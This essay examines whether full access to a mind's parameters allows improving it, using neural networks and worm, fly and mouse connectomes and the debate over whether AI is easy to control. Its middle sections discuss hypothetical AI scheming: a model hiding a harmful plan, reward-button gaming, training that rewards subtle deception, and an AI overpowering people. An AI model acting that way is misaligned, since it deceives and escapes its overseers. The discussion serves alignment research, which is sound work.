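# Why complete access to a mind's parameters falls short of the ability to improve it

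## What it means to have every parameter of a mind

Parameters are stored quantities that determine how a system responds to input. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, they are numbers in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can read, copy and overwrite all of them. The rough equivalents in animals are the strengths of the connections between nerve cells, which affect behavior, and the letters of DNA, which affect how the body and brain grow. Biologists have mapped the complete wiring of a small worm's nervous system and of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, and a laboratory can read a person's whole genome in days. Whether someone who knows all of a system's parameters can improve it depends on what that knowledge allows them to do.

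### Weights, activations and training

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if a neuron has the weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Many networks then apply a simple rule, such as replacing any negative sum with zero, which leaves the 5 unchanged. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The 5 is an activation, a number the network computes for a particular input. If the inputs are 1 and 3 instead, the weights are still 2 and −1, but the sum is −1, so the rule makes the activation 0.

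Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance. They start with random values and use gradient descent, which computes how each parameter affects a measured error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it.

The two-input neuron can illustrate one step of gradient descent. Suppose the right output for the inputs 3 and 1 is 3, and the error is the square of the difference, so an output of 5 has an error of 4. Using calculus, we find that the error rises at a rate of 12 as the first weight increases and at a rate of 4 as the second does. Gradient descent moves both weights in the opposite direction, in proportion to these slopes. With a step size of 0.01, the weights change from 2 and −1 to 1.88 and −1.04, which lowers the output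 to 4.6 and the error to 2.56. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the output and 3. For a language model, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text, and training repeats the exercise trillions of times.

Developers can later resume training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, which is called fine-tuning. This can also change outputs that nobody meant to change. In the little neuron, for example, that single step changed the output for the inputs 1 and 0 from 2 to 1.88. An unintended change caused by an edit aimed at something else is called an off-target effect.

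### Synapses, chemicals and DNA letters

The closest thing a brain has to a weight is the strength of a synapse, the contact through which one neuron influences another. Neuroscientists can map the connectome, which shows which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which describes a map of a whole fly brain, reserves the word "connectome" for an entire nervous system or at least an entire brain, much as "genome" means all of an organism's DNA.

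Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn in *Connectomes*, a review centred on the fly, that synapse counts do not translate directly into synaptic strength. Synapses also have signs, because some excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it, which corresponds to the minus sign in the arithmetic above. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that nearly all connectomes come from electron microscopes, which capture very little about the molecules that determine a synapse's sign and strength. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, a study of three-neuron wiring patterns in a worm with about 300 neurons, only 40% of the patterns could be interpreted because signs were missing.

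A programmer chooses the rule that an artificial neuron follows, so the rule is in the code. Real neurons differ in how easily they fire and how fast they add up their inputs, and their synapses change with use. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measured how much a model's results can depend on such unknowns. One of Liu's models covers the mushroom body, a part of the fly brain that learns about smells. Liu tested whether the model remembers odours better with the fly's real wiring than with a shuffled version. When Liu tuned the unmeasured values separately for each wiring, one set of real connections was more accurate than the shuffled ones by 0.09. When Liu allowed only values that fit independent measurements, the same connections were less accurate by 0.09. Liu attributes this reversal to the model rather than the fly, because at the most realistic values the model with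 the real wiring fails to learn at all. Other conclusions held under every way of tuning, including that separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improve learning.

Neurons also influence one another chemically, outside their synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that act over seconds to hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 461 known peptide-receptor pairs. In an ordinary language model, by contrast, neurons influence one another only through arithmetic that anyone with the file and the code can inspect.

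DNA letters are parameters only by analogy. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) estimate that human DNA, which acts through some 20,000 genes, holds at most 6 billion bits of information. That is about 750 megabytes, roughly a twentieth of the space that eight billion weights occupy at 16 bits each. Lillicrap and Kording liken the genome less to a trained network's weights than to the short program that sets up the network and its learning rule. Adults learned most of what they know from the world. Lillicrap and Kording give the example that adults know balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns hold them, none of which is likely to be in the DNA.

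### Six abilities inside the word "access"

A person with access to a system may be able to read its parameters, run the system or a copy of it, predict what it will do in cases nobody has run, explain why it does so, change one thing without changing others, and know which change would improve it. A network small enough to check by hand shows that having the parameter file does not provide all of these abilities, although people often talk as if it does.

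Picture a corridor fan with a switch at each end, *x* and *y*, each worth 1 when up and 0 when down. Two neurons control the fan:

A = *x* + *y*, and B = *x* + *y* − 1, with any negative result replaced by zero

speed = A − 2B

With both switches down, the speed is 0. With one up, A is 1 and B is 0, so the fan runs at speed 1. With both up, A is 2 and B is 1, so the fan stops. The network has seven weights (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 and −2, counting the constant), and anyone can read them and run the network.

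With two switches, there are only four cases to try, so running the network is as good as predicting it. With a hundred switches there would be more than 10³⁰ cases, and each run would show the output for only one. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that the board game Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games. There are also too many texts that someone might type into a chatbot to list, so prediction needs some shortcut that the weights do not provide.

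To explain the network, a person has to work out the rule "the fan runs when exactly one switch is up", which isn't written anywhere in the seven numbers. The rule doesn't determine the numbers either, because other networks fit it equally well. One of them uses C = *x* − *y* and D = *y* − *x*, again with negatives set to zero, and adds the two to get the speed. It gives the same result in all four cases. Many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, which is called degeneracy. The two networks differ only on untested inputs. If the switches are replaced with dimmers and both are set to one half, the network with A and B runs the fan at full speed, while the other leaves it off.

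Suppose the owner wants the fan to stay off when only switch *x* is up, with everything else unchanged. In the network with C and D, changing the weight on C from 1 to 0 in the final sum achieves this. In the network with A and B, the obvious edit is to cut the weight from *x* to A. The fan then stays off when only *x* is up, but with both switches up the speed is −1 and the fan turns backwards. No change to any other single weight works either. Because the two networks behaved identically before the edits, nobody could have told from their behaviour which one allowed the owner's change through a single weight.

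The weights don't determine whether a change to them is an improvement. If the −2 becomes −1, the fan keeps running when both switches are up. In a corridor that is a fault, because a person at the far end can no longer turn the fan off. The same change is an improvement in a workshop where each raised switch means that someone needs air.

A patient person can work out everything about a network with seven weights except what its owner wants. Large systems can be just as easy to understand if people designed them part by part. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say what every number in it meant and predict with some confidence what changing one would do. Nobody chose the numbers in a trained network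 to have particular meanings. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observed that researchers knew such a network's full wiring, the behaviour of each neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, but still lacked a meaningful understanding of how it worked. Four years later, Lillicrap and Kording found that little had changed. They argued that a network's architecture, learning rule and measure of error are far more useful than its finished weights to anyone who wants to alter it.

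Researchers have made progress since then but have also met complications. Quanta Magazine reports that they can locate where a model stores certain facts, yet can sometimes alter its knowledge of a concept by changing a different part of the model. They have also switched off one part of a model and seen other parts take over its function.

Running a copy is harder for a brain than for an artificial neural network, where a copied model file is the same model. Brain modellers have to fill in every value that the map lacks. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore distinguish a simulation, which need only match the original's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Borrowed values can still produce working behaviour. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a network of 172,433 neurons took its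 wiring from a fly and its other settings from an earlier model. Linked to a simulated body by two fixed rules, it reached 95% of 32 odour sources, against 18% for a rewired version. The wiring evidently accounts for much of the function, though the result alone does not explain how.

### Repairing a fault, adding a skill, changing a value

"Improvement" also needs splitting up, because the three things people most often mean by it are not equally hard.

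A repair restores a response that people already agree is right. When the research lab Transluce asked the language model Llama 3.1-8B whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, it chose 9.11. The researchers found unusually strong activations linked to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed these activations, the model answered correctly. Such a fix lasts only while someone keeps applying it, because it doesn't change the weights. Biologists have made repairs too. *Long-term editing of brain circuits using an engineered electrical synapse* (Ransey, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that restored normal behaviour in worms with deliberately disrupted circuits.

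When someone adds a new skill to a system, a test can score the result, but no healthy original exists to show what the parameters should be. Removing a skill is easier. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, a 2020 review, describes mice that learned to balance on a rotating rod. The experimenters then used light to destroy the synapses that this training had strengthened, and the mice lost the new skill but kept one they had learned earlier. To do this, the experimenters needed to know which synapses had changed. To add a skill, they would have needed to know what to change the synapses to. *Exploiting the molecular diversity of the synapse to investigate neuronal communication*, a 2022 review, noted that nobody had yet created a realistic memory by manipulating synapses.

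A value here means something a system pursues or refuses. The closest thing to changing a value in the worm may be an experiment by Rabinowitch, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2014), in *Rewiring neural circuits by the insertion of ectopic electrical synapses*. Worms normally crawl towards benzaldehyde, an attractive odour. The team made a type of smell-sensing neuron, AWC, and its partner, AIY, produce a mouse protein that joins cells electrically. This flipped the link between them from inhibitory to excitatory, and the worms stopped seeking the odour. Earlier work had shown that worms without any AIY neurons still find such odours, so removing AIY would not have predicted the effect of rewiring it. The protein also had an off-target effect. Worms with it in AWC alone navigated somewhat worse, probably because the left and right AWC neurons had joined to each other.

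It is hard to tell whether those worms no longer wanted the odour or could no longer find it. The same problem arises when trying to change values in other systems, because a lost ability and a changed aim can look alike from outside. Values also have to hold in situations nobody has tested, so they depend more than repairs do on generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to new cases.

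### What people can read and write today

Writing to a brain mostly means acting on kinds of cell, not on single synapses. Ransey and colleagues wanted to join two chosen cell types in a mouse using proteins called connexins. Most connexins also dock with copies of themselves, so cells of the same type link up by accident, as the worm's AWC neurons illustrate. The team tested about 70 mutations at 16 positions on each of two fish connexins, but no single mutation gave a pair that docked with neither the mouse's own connexins nor copies of themselves. They had to model the docking on a computer to design a pair that avoided both. The engineered synapse strengthened communication between the chosen cell types and changed the animals' behaviour.

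The table's figures for the worm come from Zanichelli and colleagues, those for the fly from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), and the mouse's cell and synapse counts from *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. A functional map is a measured record of how activity in one neuron changes activity in others. Better instruments could fill many of the gaps for the three animals. The language model has no such gaps, so the only work left is interpretation.

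| System | Readable | Missing | Writable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Wiring of about ten individuals; activity of about half the neurons at once; a functional map covering 23,433 pairs of head neurons | Many synapse signs and strengths; a full account of chemical signalling | New electrical synapses between chosen neurons; activity of chosen neurons, by light |
| Fly | Wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections | How easily neurons fire, strength per synapse, speed, and how synapses change with use | Activity of chosen cell types, on or off, by light |
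| Mouse | Wiring of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with over 200,000 cells and 0.5 billion synapses; activity of about 75,000 neurons there | Synapse-level wiring of more than 99% of the brain; most molecular detail | Electrical synapses between two chosen cell types; erasure of newly strengthened synapses |
| Human genome | Every letter | How most variants combine to affect traits; anything learned after conception | Chosen letters in living cells, with gene-editing tools such as CRISPR |
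| Language model | Every weight and every activation | What most of the numbers mean; a general way to predict responses to new prompts | Any weight, to any value, in any number of copies |

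## The argument that full access makes a mind easy to change

Long before today's language models, some researchers expected that a mind made of software would read and rewrite its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, called such a program a "seed AI". In *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that human programmers work at a disadvantage. They can think about their own thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and they write code roughly as a blind painter would paint, one dot at a time. An AI could have a built-in sense for code, as people have sight.

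Yudkowsky did not expect access to be enough. The paper describes four stages in a program's understanding of itself. At the first, the program can tidy its code but not change the underlying method, as some ordinary software tools do. At the second, it can recognise that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose. At the third, it can connect a measure of its own thinking, such as how fast it retrieves a useful concept, to the algorithm responsible. It can trace the idea of intelligence down to its own source code and stored data only at the fourth. Yudkowsky also assumed that people would design the program for this, so that its parts would have purposes to discover. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network one by one, and an old version of the LessWrong wiki article *Seed AI* conceded that neural networks might find it much harder to improve themselves.

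The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "editability" among the advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He wrote that one could easily add neurons to a region of a brain emulated on a computer, or make its neurons fire more readily, and see what happened. His claim is that such experiments would be easy to run, which leaves open whether anyone would know which edit to try. He also cautioned that digital minds could swap memories as files only if they stored them in a shared format, which the first brain emulations would lack.

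### The white-box argument

By 2023 the most capable AIs were neural networks, and the case for easy editing took a new form. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, was writing against proposals to halt AI research. (Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a network mean.) Children and pets are "black boxes" to the people who raise them, argued Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, because almost everything that happens in their brains is out of sight. Neural networks are "white boxes". Belrose and another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, expanded the argument later that year in an essay called *AI is easy to control*. It can be set out in five steps:

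1. Anyone who holds a neural network can read and overwrite everything in it at almost no cost.
2. For any behaviour they can score, an algorithm can therefore compute how to change every weight so that the score improves.
3. This computation includes all of the network's internal processing, so a network can hardly hide a bad plan from it.
4. Nobody can do this to a brain, yet the cruder methods of parents work fairly well, since most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others decently.
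5. People should therefore be able to shape an AI more reliably than parents shape a child.

The comparison with parents is the easiest step to dispute. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how AIs might come to resemble brains, argues that it gives parents too much credit. He thinks evolution gave humans the drives that make most of them sociable, and that parents are no more responsible for adults being kind than for their having four-chambered hearts. If so, the success of child-rearing is weak evidence of how well rewards would work on a mind without those drives. Belrose does give evolution a role. The brain's reward system changes neural circuits directly, and Belrose cites the empathy and parental instincts it reliably produces as evidence that simple reward signals can shape motives.

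The first two steps don't depend on any comparison with children. A developer can copy a network exactly, so a procedure that works on one copy works on all of them. Pope pointed out that spending $50 million to control one person perfectly would make little economic sense, but the same sum spent on an AI would cover every copy. A developer can also run a network twice on the same input with one weight changed, and know that any difference in the output comes from that weight. People remember experiments and adapt to them, but a developer can reload a network's saved state after each trial or bad edit.

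Gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the error, matter more than any of these. Someone could estimate them by nudging the weights one at a time and rerunning the network after each nudge. That would take seven extra runs for a fan controller with seven weights, and eight billion for a language model with eight billion weights. Backpropagation, the calculation gradient descent relies on, works backwards from the error and finds all the gradients at once, with about as much computation as two more runs.

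Belrose claimed that the same would hold for brains. If people could observe and modify everything going on in a human brain, an optimisation algorithm could calculate the exact synaptic changes that would produce a desired behaviour. That calculation requires more than the ability to read and set synapses. Backpropagation uses the equations that connect each weight to the output, and for an artificial network those equations are in the code. A surgeon who could read and set any synapse but didn't have the equations would have to test synapses to learn their effects. Belrose puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 100 trillion, so testing each of them once, at one per second, would take about three million years, and the brain would go on learning throughout. The claim is plausible only if "everything" includes the rules that neurons follow, and preferably a copy of the brain to run.

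### Adjusting a system without understanding it

Many critics replied that having the weights is not the same as understanding them. In a quick response written after skimming the longer essay, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said that the gap between the two was huge and that interpretability research was closing it too slowly. A commenter on Belrose's essay compared the situation to walking past a dumpster with a suitcase full of money in it. The passer-by could freely take the money but doesn't know it is there. The same commenter imagined giving a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code, the form that a machine runs, without the names and notes its programmers wrote. The engineer could inspect every bit of it but would probably still call it a black box.

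Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. The argument was that an optimiser that can use a system's internals controls the system better than one that cannot, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. Belrose gave the commenter a similar answer, saying that gradient descent costs next to nothing to run. Belrose thought it was sufficient for "good-enough alignment", meaning getting an AI to pursue what people intend. Compiled code is hard to modify, but anyone with a trillion weights can fine-tune them. A developer who worried that the old model might persist beneath the fine-tuning could have the fine-tuned model write new training data, then train a fresh network on it.

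The commenter replied that being easy to adjust and being easy to understand are separate properties. An old thermostat with a bending metal strip takes half a minute to understand, but nobody can adjust it if the dial is broken. A sealed box covered in knobs is easy to adjust but may be impossible to understand. A language model is more like the box, except that gradient descent can be used to find which way to turn every knob.

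This distinction settles part of the dispute. The suitcase comparison is a good reason to reject Belrose's claim that people can analyse networks "however we want at essentially no cost". It is a much weaker objection to the claim about optimisation, because gradient descent finds useful changes that nobody knew to look for, as long as somebody can specify what counts as useful.

Confusion between the two properties has reached governments as well as internet forums. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a partner at the firm who made the same claim to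 the US Senate later admitted that it was untrue.

Byrnes was tired of arguing about the two terms and proposed replacing them with two facts that all sides should accept. First, anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Second, explaining satisfactorily why the model answered "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas aeroplane designers can usually explain fairly quickly why a plane tends to pitch left in thin air. Kaj Sotala, commenting under Byrnes's essay, doubted that it would take decades and expected a fairly rigorous set of tools for such questions in less than ten years. Byrnes thought neither fact alone was enough reason for optimism or pessimism.

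AI developers improve systems they can't explain. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book. Researchers found a useful component for language models, SwiGLU, by a kind of blind testing, and attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show how little experts understand. It also supports Pope's argument, since the component worked anyway. But the researchers could tell from a score when they had succeeded.

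### What a good score leaves open

A score on the four switch positions can't distinguish the two fan controllers described earlier, which disagree only once dimmers replace the switches. Both networks have zero error on the switch positions, and every slope is zero too, so gradient descent would leave them unchanged. If the owner adds a dimmer setting to the training cases, gradient descent can start to correct whichever network is wrong, but the owner has to think of adding it. Another reader of the white-box argument objected more generally that far more behaviours are consistent with the training data than anyone would want.

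Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, gave an example closer to language models in a comment under Byrnes's essay. Suppose that during fine-tuning the human overseers press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. A model that aims to make people happy and a model that aims to get the button pressed would earn the same rewards. They would behave differently only when the second model found some other way to get the button pressed. Marks also worried about overseers who make mistakes. If they systematically give higher scores to answers that merely look good, training will favour subtle deception, and a more powerful optimiser makes this worse. Still, Marks agreed with Belrose and Pope that access to a network's internals is a real advantage that parents lack.

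Belrose argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely, because it favours the simplest solution that performs well and a murder plot doesn't improve the score. In the longer essay, Belrose and Pope reasoned that training can take apart the circuits behind the plot and put them to better use. This is a reasonable point about language models. Nobody can predict every next word, so a language model, unlike the fan controllers, always has some error left to reduce, and its weights always have other possible uses. The point is weaker for abilities that do raise the score. A commenter on Belrose's essay noted that many tests reward planning, and that a model that plans well might plan something harmful once its situation changes.

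Byrnes objected that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain may not erase it. Byrnes guessed that the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent, so Belrose's argument might hold for language models but fail for future AIs that learn as brains do. Such AIs would also keep changing as they worked, so the results of an experiment on one of them might no longer apply after it had learned something new. Belrose replied by asking why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire. Belrose added that developers could let an AI keep learning during their experiments and observe the effects, and could still interrupt its reasoning or return it to an earlier state. Belrose thought the argument held for any AI that people shape with an optimiser that uses its internals.

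The two sides are closer on the central question than their slogans suggest. In the discussion under the original essay, Belrose wrote that people can clearly steer an AI's behaviour in training and that "the question is just whether this generalizes". Some critics say that training only teaches an AI to play a nicer character, without making it adopt the intended goals. For Belrose, adopting a goal means something like continuing to pursue it in new situations, so this is also a question about generalisation, which researchers already know a fair amount about. Belrose read the evidence from the language models of 2023 as encouraging. Marks pointed out that users could get those models to produce racist text with little effort, although their developers had meant to rule it out for every input. Belrose thought that a well-meaning human mind copied onto a computer would be just as easy to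 manipulate. Much of the evidence on how training generalises is more recent than this exchange.

Soares expected generalisation to fail in the cases that mattered most. An AI might learn perfectly well what people want without caring about it, and nobody could safely test what it would do once it was able to overpower them. Newtonian mechanics passed every test for two centuries before it turned out to be wrong at very high energies, and Soares saw no reason to expect more from the first theory of artificial minds. Soares also thought that long before researchers knew enough to align a network, they would notice wasteful parts of its design and use that knowledge to build more powerful networks.

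### Reading a mind and arranging it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AIs much as a gardener grows a plant, by supplying the right conditions without needing to understand the biology. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that they also compare a model's weights to DNA. Scientists know a lot about cells and can link particular genes to particular traits, but they would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person will behave across a wide range of conditions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, AI engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour.

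Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, as their standard for real understanding. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts its engineers, who knew the whole meaning of each number in the program, with biochemists who suspect that some protein plays a part in Parkinson's disease. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that all interpretability research so far has reached less than a thousandth of the engineers' level of understanding, though they say they did not calculate this figure. Yudkowsky praised Transluce for fixing Llama's mistake in comparing 9.9 and 9.11, but said that fixing a comparable fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

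The contrast accurately describes two kinds of engineering, but control may not require the kind of understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had. Knowing exactly what a number stood for did not tell them whether increasing it would win more games. A person with a score and an optimiser can answer that sort of question without knowing what the number stands for.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a complete description can be at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner wants to hear about gears, and a correct answer about quantum fields would be useless. Similarly, a person could know everything about a model's weights, its activations and gradient descent, and still be baffled when the model did something unexpected. Most interpretability research studies activations, which may show what a model is computing at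 a given moment. Explaining why it computes that is harder and involves the weights.

They argue that even successfully reading a mind "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking". They expect that knowing what AIs are thinking would help alignment research enormously, but they don't expect it to solve the problem. A developer who found signs of a harmful plan in a model's activations would still need a way to remove the plan without changing the model's other behaviour.

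### What would count for each side

The difficulty of explaining the brains of the worm, the fly and the mouse doesn't by itself refute Pope and Belrose. Nobody can copy those brains exactly or compute gradients through the living tissue, so we should expect slow progress on them even if the white-box argument is right. The real test is language models, where developers have all the advantages on Belrose's list. For the argument to hold, training would have to produce a chosen change without anyone understanding the weights, and the change would have to last in situations not covered in training, without damaging the model's other abilities. Good results on the training cases alone would be weak evidence of this, as the fan controllers show.

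If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, fully readable systems should remain hard to explain even when they are small and researchers can run any experiment on them. Edits chosen by reading a model's internals should often miss their target or have unintended effects. Models should also pass their developers' tests and then behave differently elsewhere. If researchers completely explained a small network, they would show that training can produce something people understand, though a model with billions of weights might still be too complex for them to explain. The comparison with DNA can be tested by checking whether breeders can change a trait by selecting for it without knowing what most of the letters in the genome do. If they can, optimisation without understanding works in biology too. An AI that could choose good edits to another model's weights would revive the old expectation that software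 would rewrite itself, this time for networks that nobody designed to be read.

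## The worm whose wiring has been known since 1986

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. Hermaphrodites, the common form, all have the same 302 neurons, so biologists have named each neuron and can find it in any of them. Researchers can't run gradient descent on a living worm, but they can destroy single neurons, switch them on with light and watch most of the nervous system at once. If researchers could explain any nervous system from its wiring map alone, they should be able to explain this one.

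### Making the map and using it

According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Sydney Brenner's group at Cambridge began in the 1970s to preserve worms, slice them thinly and photograph the slices through an electron microscope. A later Scientific American article describes how the group drew the connections by hand with coloured pencils. The group published a nearly complete map in 1986, and counts of its synapses range from about 5,000 to 7,000. Michael Skuhersky writes in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) that the map was pieced together from five worms. It also had a large gap in the nerve cord that runs along the belly. Until *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) filled the gap, anyone who wanted the whole diagram had to assume that a few neurons in the cord were typical of the rest.

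The map records the number and direction of the synapses between neurons, as well as gap junctions, where current passes directly from cell to cell. That was enough to sort all 302 neurons into sensory neurons, motor neurons that control muscles, and interneurons that link the two.

The map also helped explain a reflex. Worms back away when touched on the head and move forward when touched on the tail. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie, then in Brenner's laboratory, used the map and some earlier findings to predict which interneurons controlled each movement. He destroyed those cells with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions. Biologists have since used the map to study how worms mate, lay eggs and respond to temperature. X. Z. Shawn Xu used it to discover four neurons that respond to light, although the worm lives in the dark between grains of soil.

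In a debate at Columbia University, when the worm was still the only animal with a complete connectome, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon granted that people had built elegant experiments on the map, but said that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied that much of what biologists know about its rapid behaviours came "through and with the connectome". The two statements are compatible, since Chalfie used the map to decide where to aim his laser but still had to do the experiment. Scott Emmons, who mapped the male worm's tail, added that behaviours more complex than a quick reflex depend on networks that nobody can interpret at a glance.

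### One unknown sign

The worm's map, like other connectomes, doesn't show whether each synapse excites or inhibits. Suppose a sensory neuron S detects food and has five synapses onto an interneuron I, which has three onto a motor neuron M. Activity is measured relative to each neuron's resting level, and the worm crawls forward when M's activity is positive and backward when it is negative. Suppose also that every synapse has a strength of 1 and that I is known to excite M. The smell of food raises S's activity by 1.

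If S excites I, then I = 5 × 1 = 5 and M = 3 × 5 = 15, so the worm crawls towards the food.

If S inhibits I: I = −5 × 1 = −5, and M = 3 × −5 = −15. The worm backs away.

The wiring map is the same in both cases. Watching the worm would show which case is true, but only because one of the two signs is known. If both are unknown, the worm approaches food whether both connections excite or both inhibit, because 3 × 5 and −3 × −5 both equal 15. This is a small case of degeneracy, and it matters to anyone who wants to change the worm, because a light that switched on I would send the worm with excitatory connections forward and the one with inhibitory connections backward. To tell them apart, an experimenter can stimulate S and record whether I becomes more or less active.

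The map also omits synaptic strengths, each neuron's response to its inputs, and the chemical signals that travel outside synapses. Researchers published a separate map of the worm's neuropeptide signals in 2023. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that neurons have, on average, more of these "wireless" connections than synaptic ones. The wireless network also has a different structure, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First map of wireless communication in the nervous system* suggests that it may therefore process information differently.

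### Stimulating neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment needed in the three-neuron example on almost every neuron in the worm's head. They engineered the worms' neurons to respond to light and to glow when calcium enters them, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds they aimed a light pulse of half a second or less at one neuron and recorded the others. From 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

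Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs (6%) had a functional connection, meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The signal could reach the second neuron by any route, including through other neurons. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition can't be seen in a neuron that is already inactive.

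The team then tested how well the wiring map could have predicted these results. They built a model of the network with connection strengths based on synapse counts, signs estimated from gene activity, and standard assumptions about how fast neurons respond. Pairs with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more. But the model's predictions of how large each response would be were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair (its R² was below zero, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers chose the signs and strengths that best fitted their own measurements, without adding any connections, the agreement improved but was still poor.

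Genes can be a bad guide to whether a connection excites or inhibits. The sensory neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit AIY, the interneuron in the rewiring experiment by Rabinowitch and colleagues, yet AFD excites AIY by releasing peptides. Other signals bypass the wiring altogether. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent. Those responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't release most peptides in the normal way. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only by signals outside the wiring.

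The model's assumptions may explain some of its failure, but not the team's finding that many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no functional connection. The new measurements also predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the map did.

The atlas comes from worms that were held still during the recordings, and the engineered strain was sluggish even when free, crawling at about 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Responses also varied between worms and between trials, sometimes even in sign, so a table of average responses is not a complete list of the worm's parameters either.

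### Hubs that don't match, and a model that does

The same Princeton laboratory then asked whether the wiring and the signalling at least had the same broad organisation. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) used an algorithm to sort neurons into communities with similar patterns of connection. The algorithm found 20 communities in the wiring and six in the signalling, and the two sets mostly grouped the neurons differently. The clearest exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose nearly separate set of neurons formed a community in both.

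Each network also had a group of hubs, neurons with many connections that are densely connected to one another. Only two neurons, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm crawl backward, were hubs in both. Using the wiring map to pick the most influential neurons would therefore have given mostly different cells from using the recordings. Neurons measured more often tended to show more functional connections, but Dvali and colleagues calculated that this could not account for the hubs. They counted each connection only as present or absent, so a comparison that included connection strengths might find more similarity between the two networks.

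Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), two of them connected with the same laboratory, found the map more useful. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, they built a model in which each neuron's activity depends on what its partners were doing a moment earlier. They allowed connections only where the worm has synapses, and fitted the strengths and signs to the recordings. On worms not used for fitting, the model matched the neurons' responses 92% as well as those responses were reproducible, which is close to the best possible given the differences between worms. It also predicted responses between neurons with no direct synapse, by passing signals through several others. The model did much worse with a shuffled connectome, and adding connections that the worm lacks did not improve it.

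This is more consistent with the earlier failure than it seems. The 2023 model took its numbers from anatomy or fitted them under simplifying assumptions, whereas the newer one learned them from a large set of recordings. The wiring determined which numbers it had to learn. The 302 neurons form 90,902 ordered pairs, and even if each of the 7,000 synapses joined a different pair, more than nine-tenths of the pairs would have no synapse. Ruling these out makes the rest far easier to learn.

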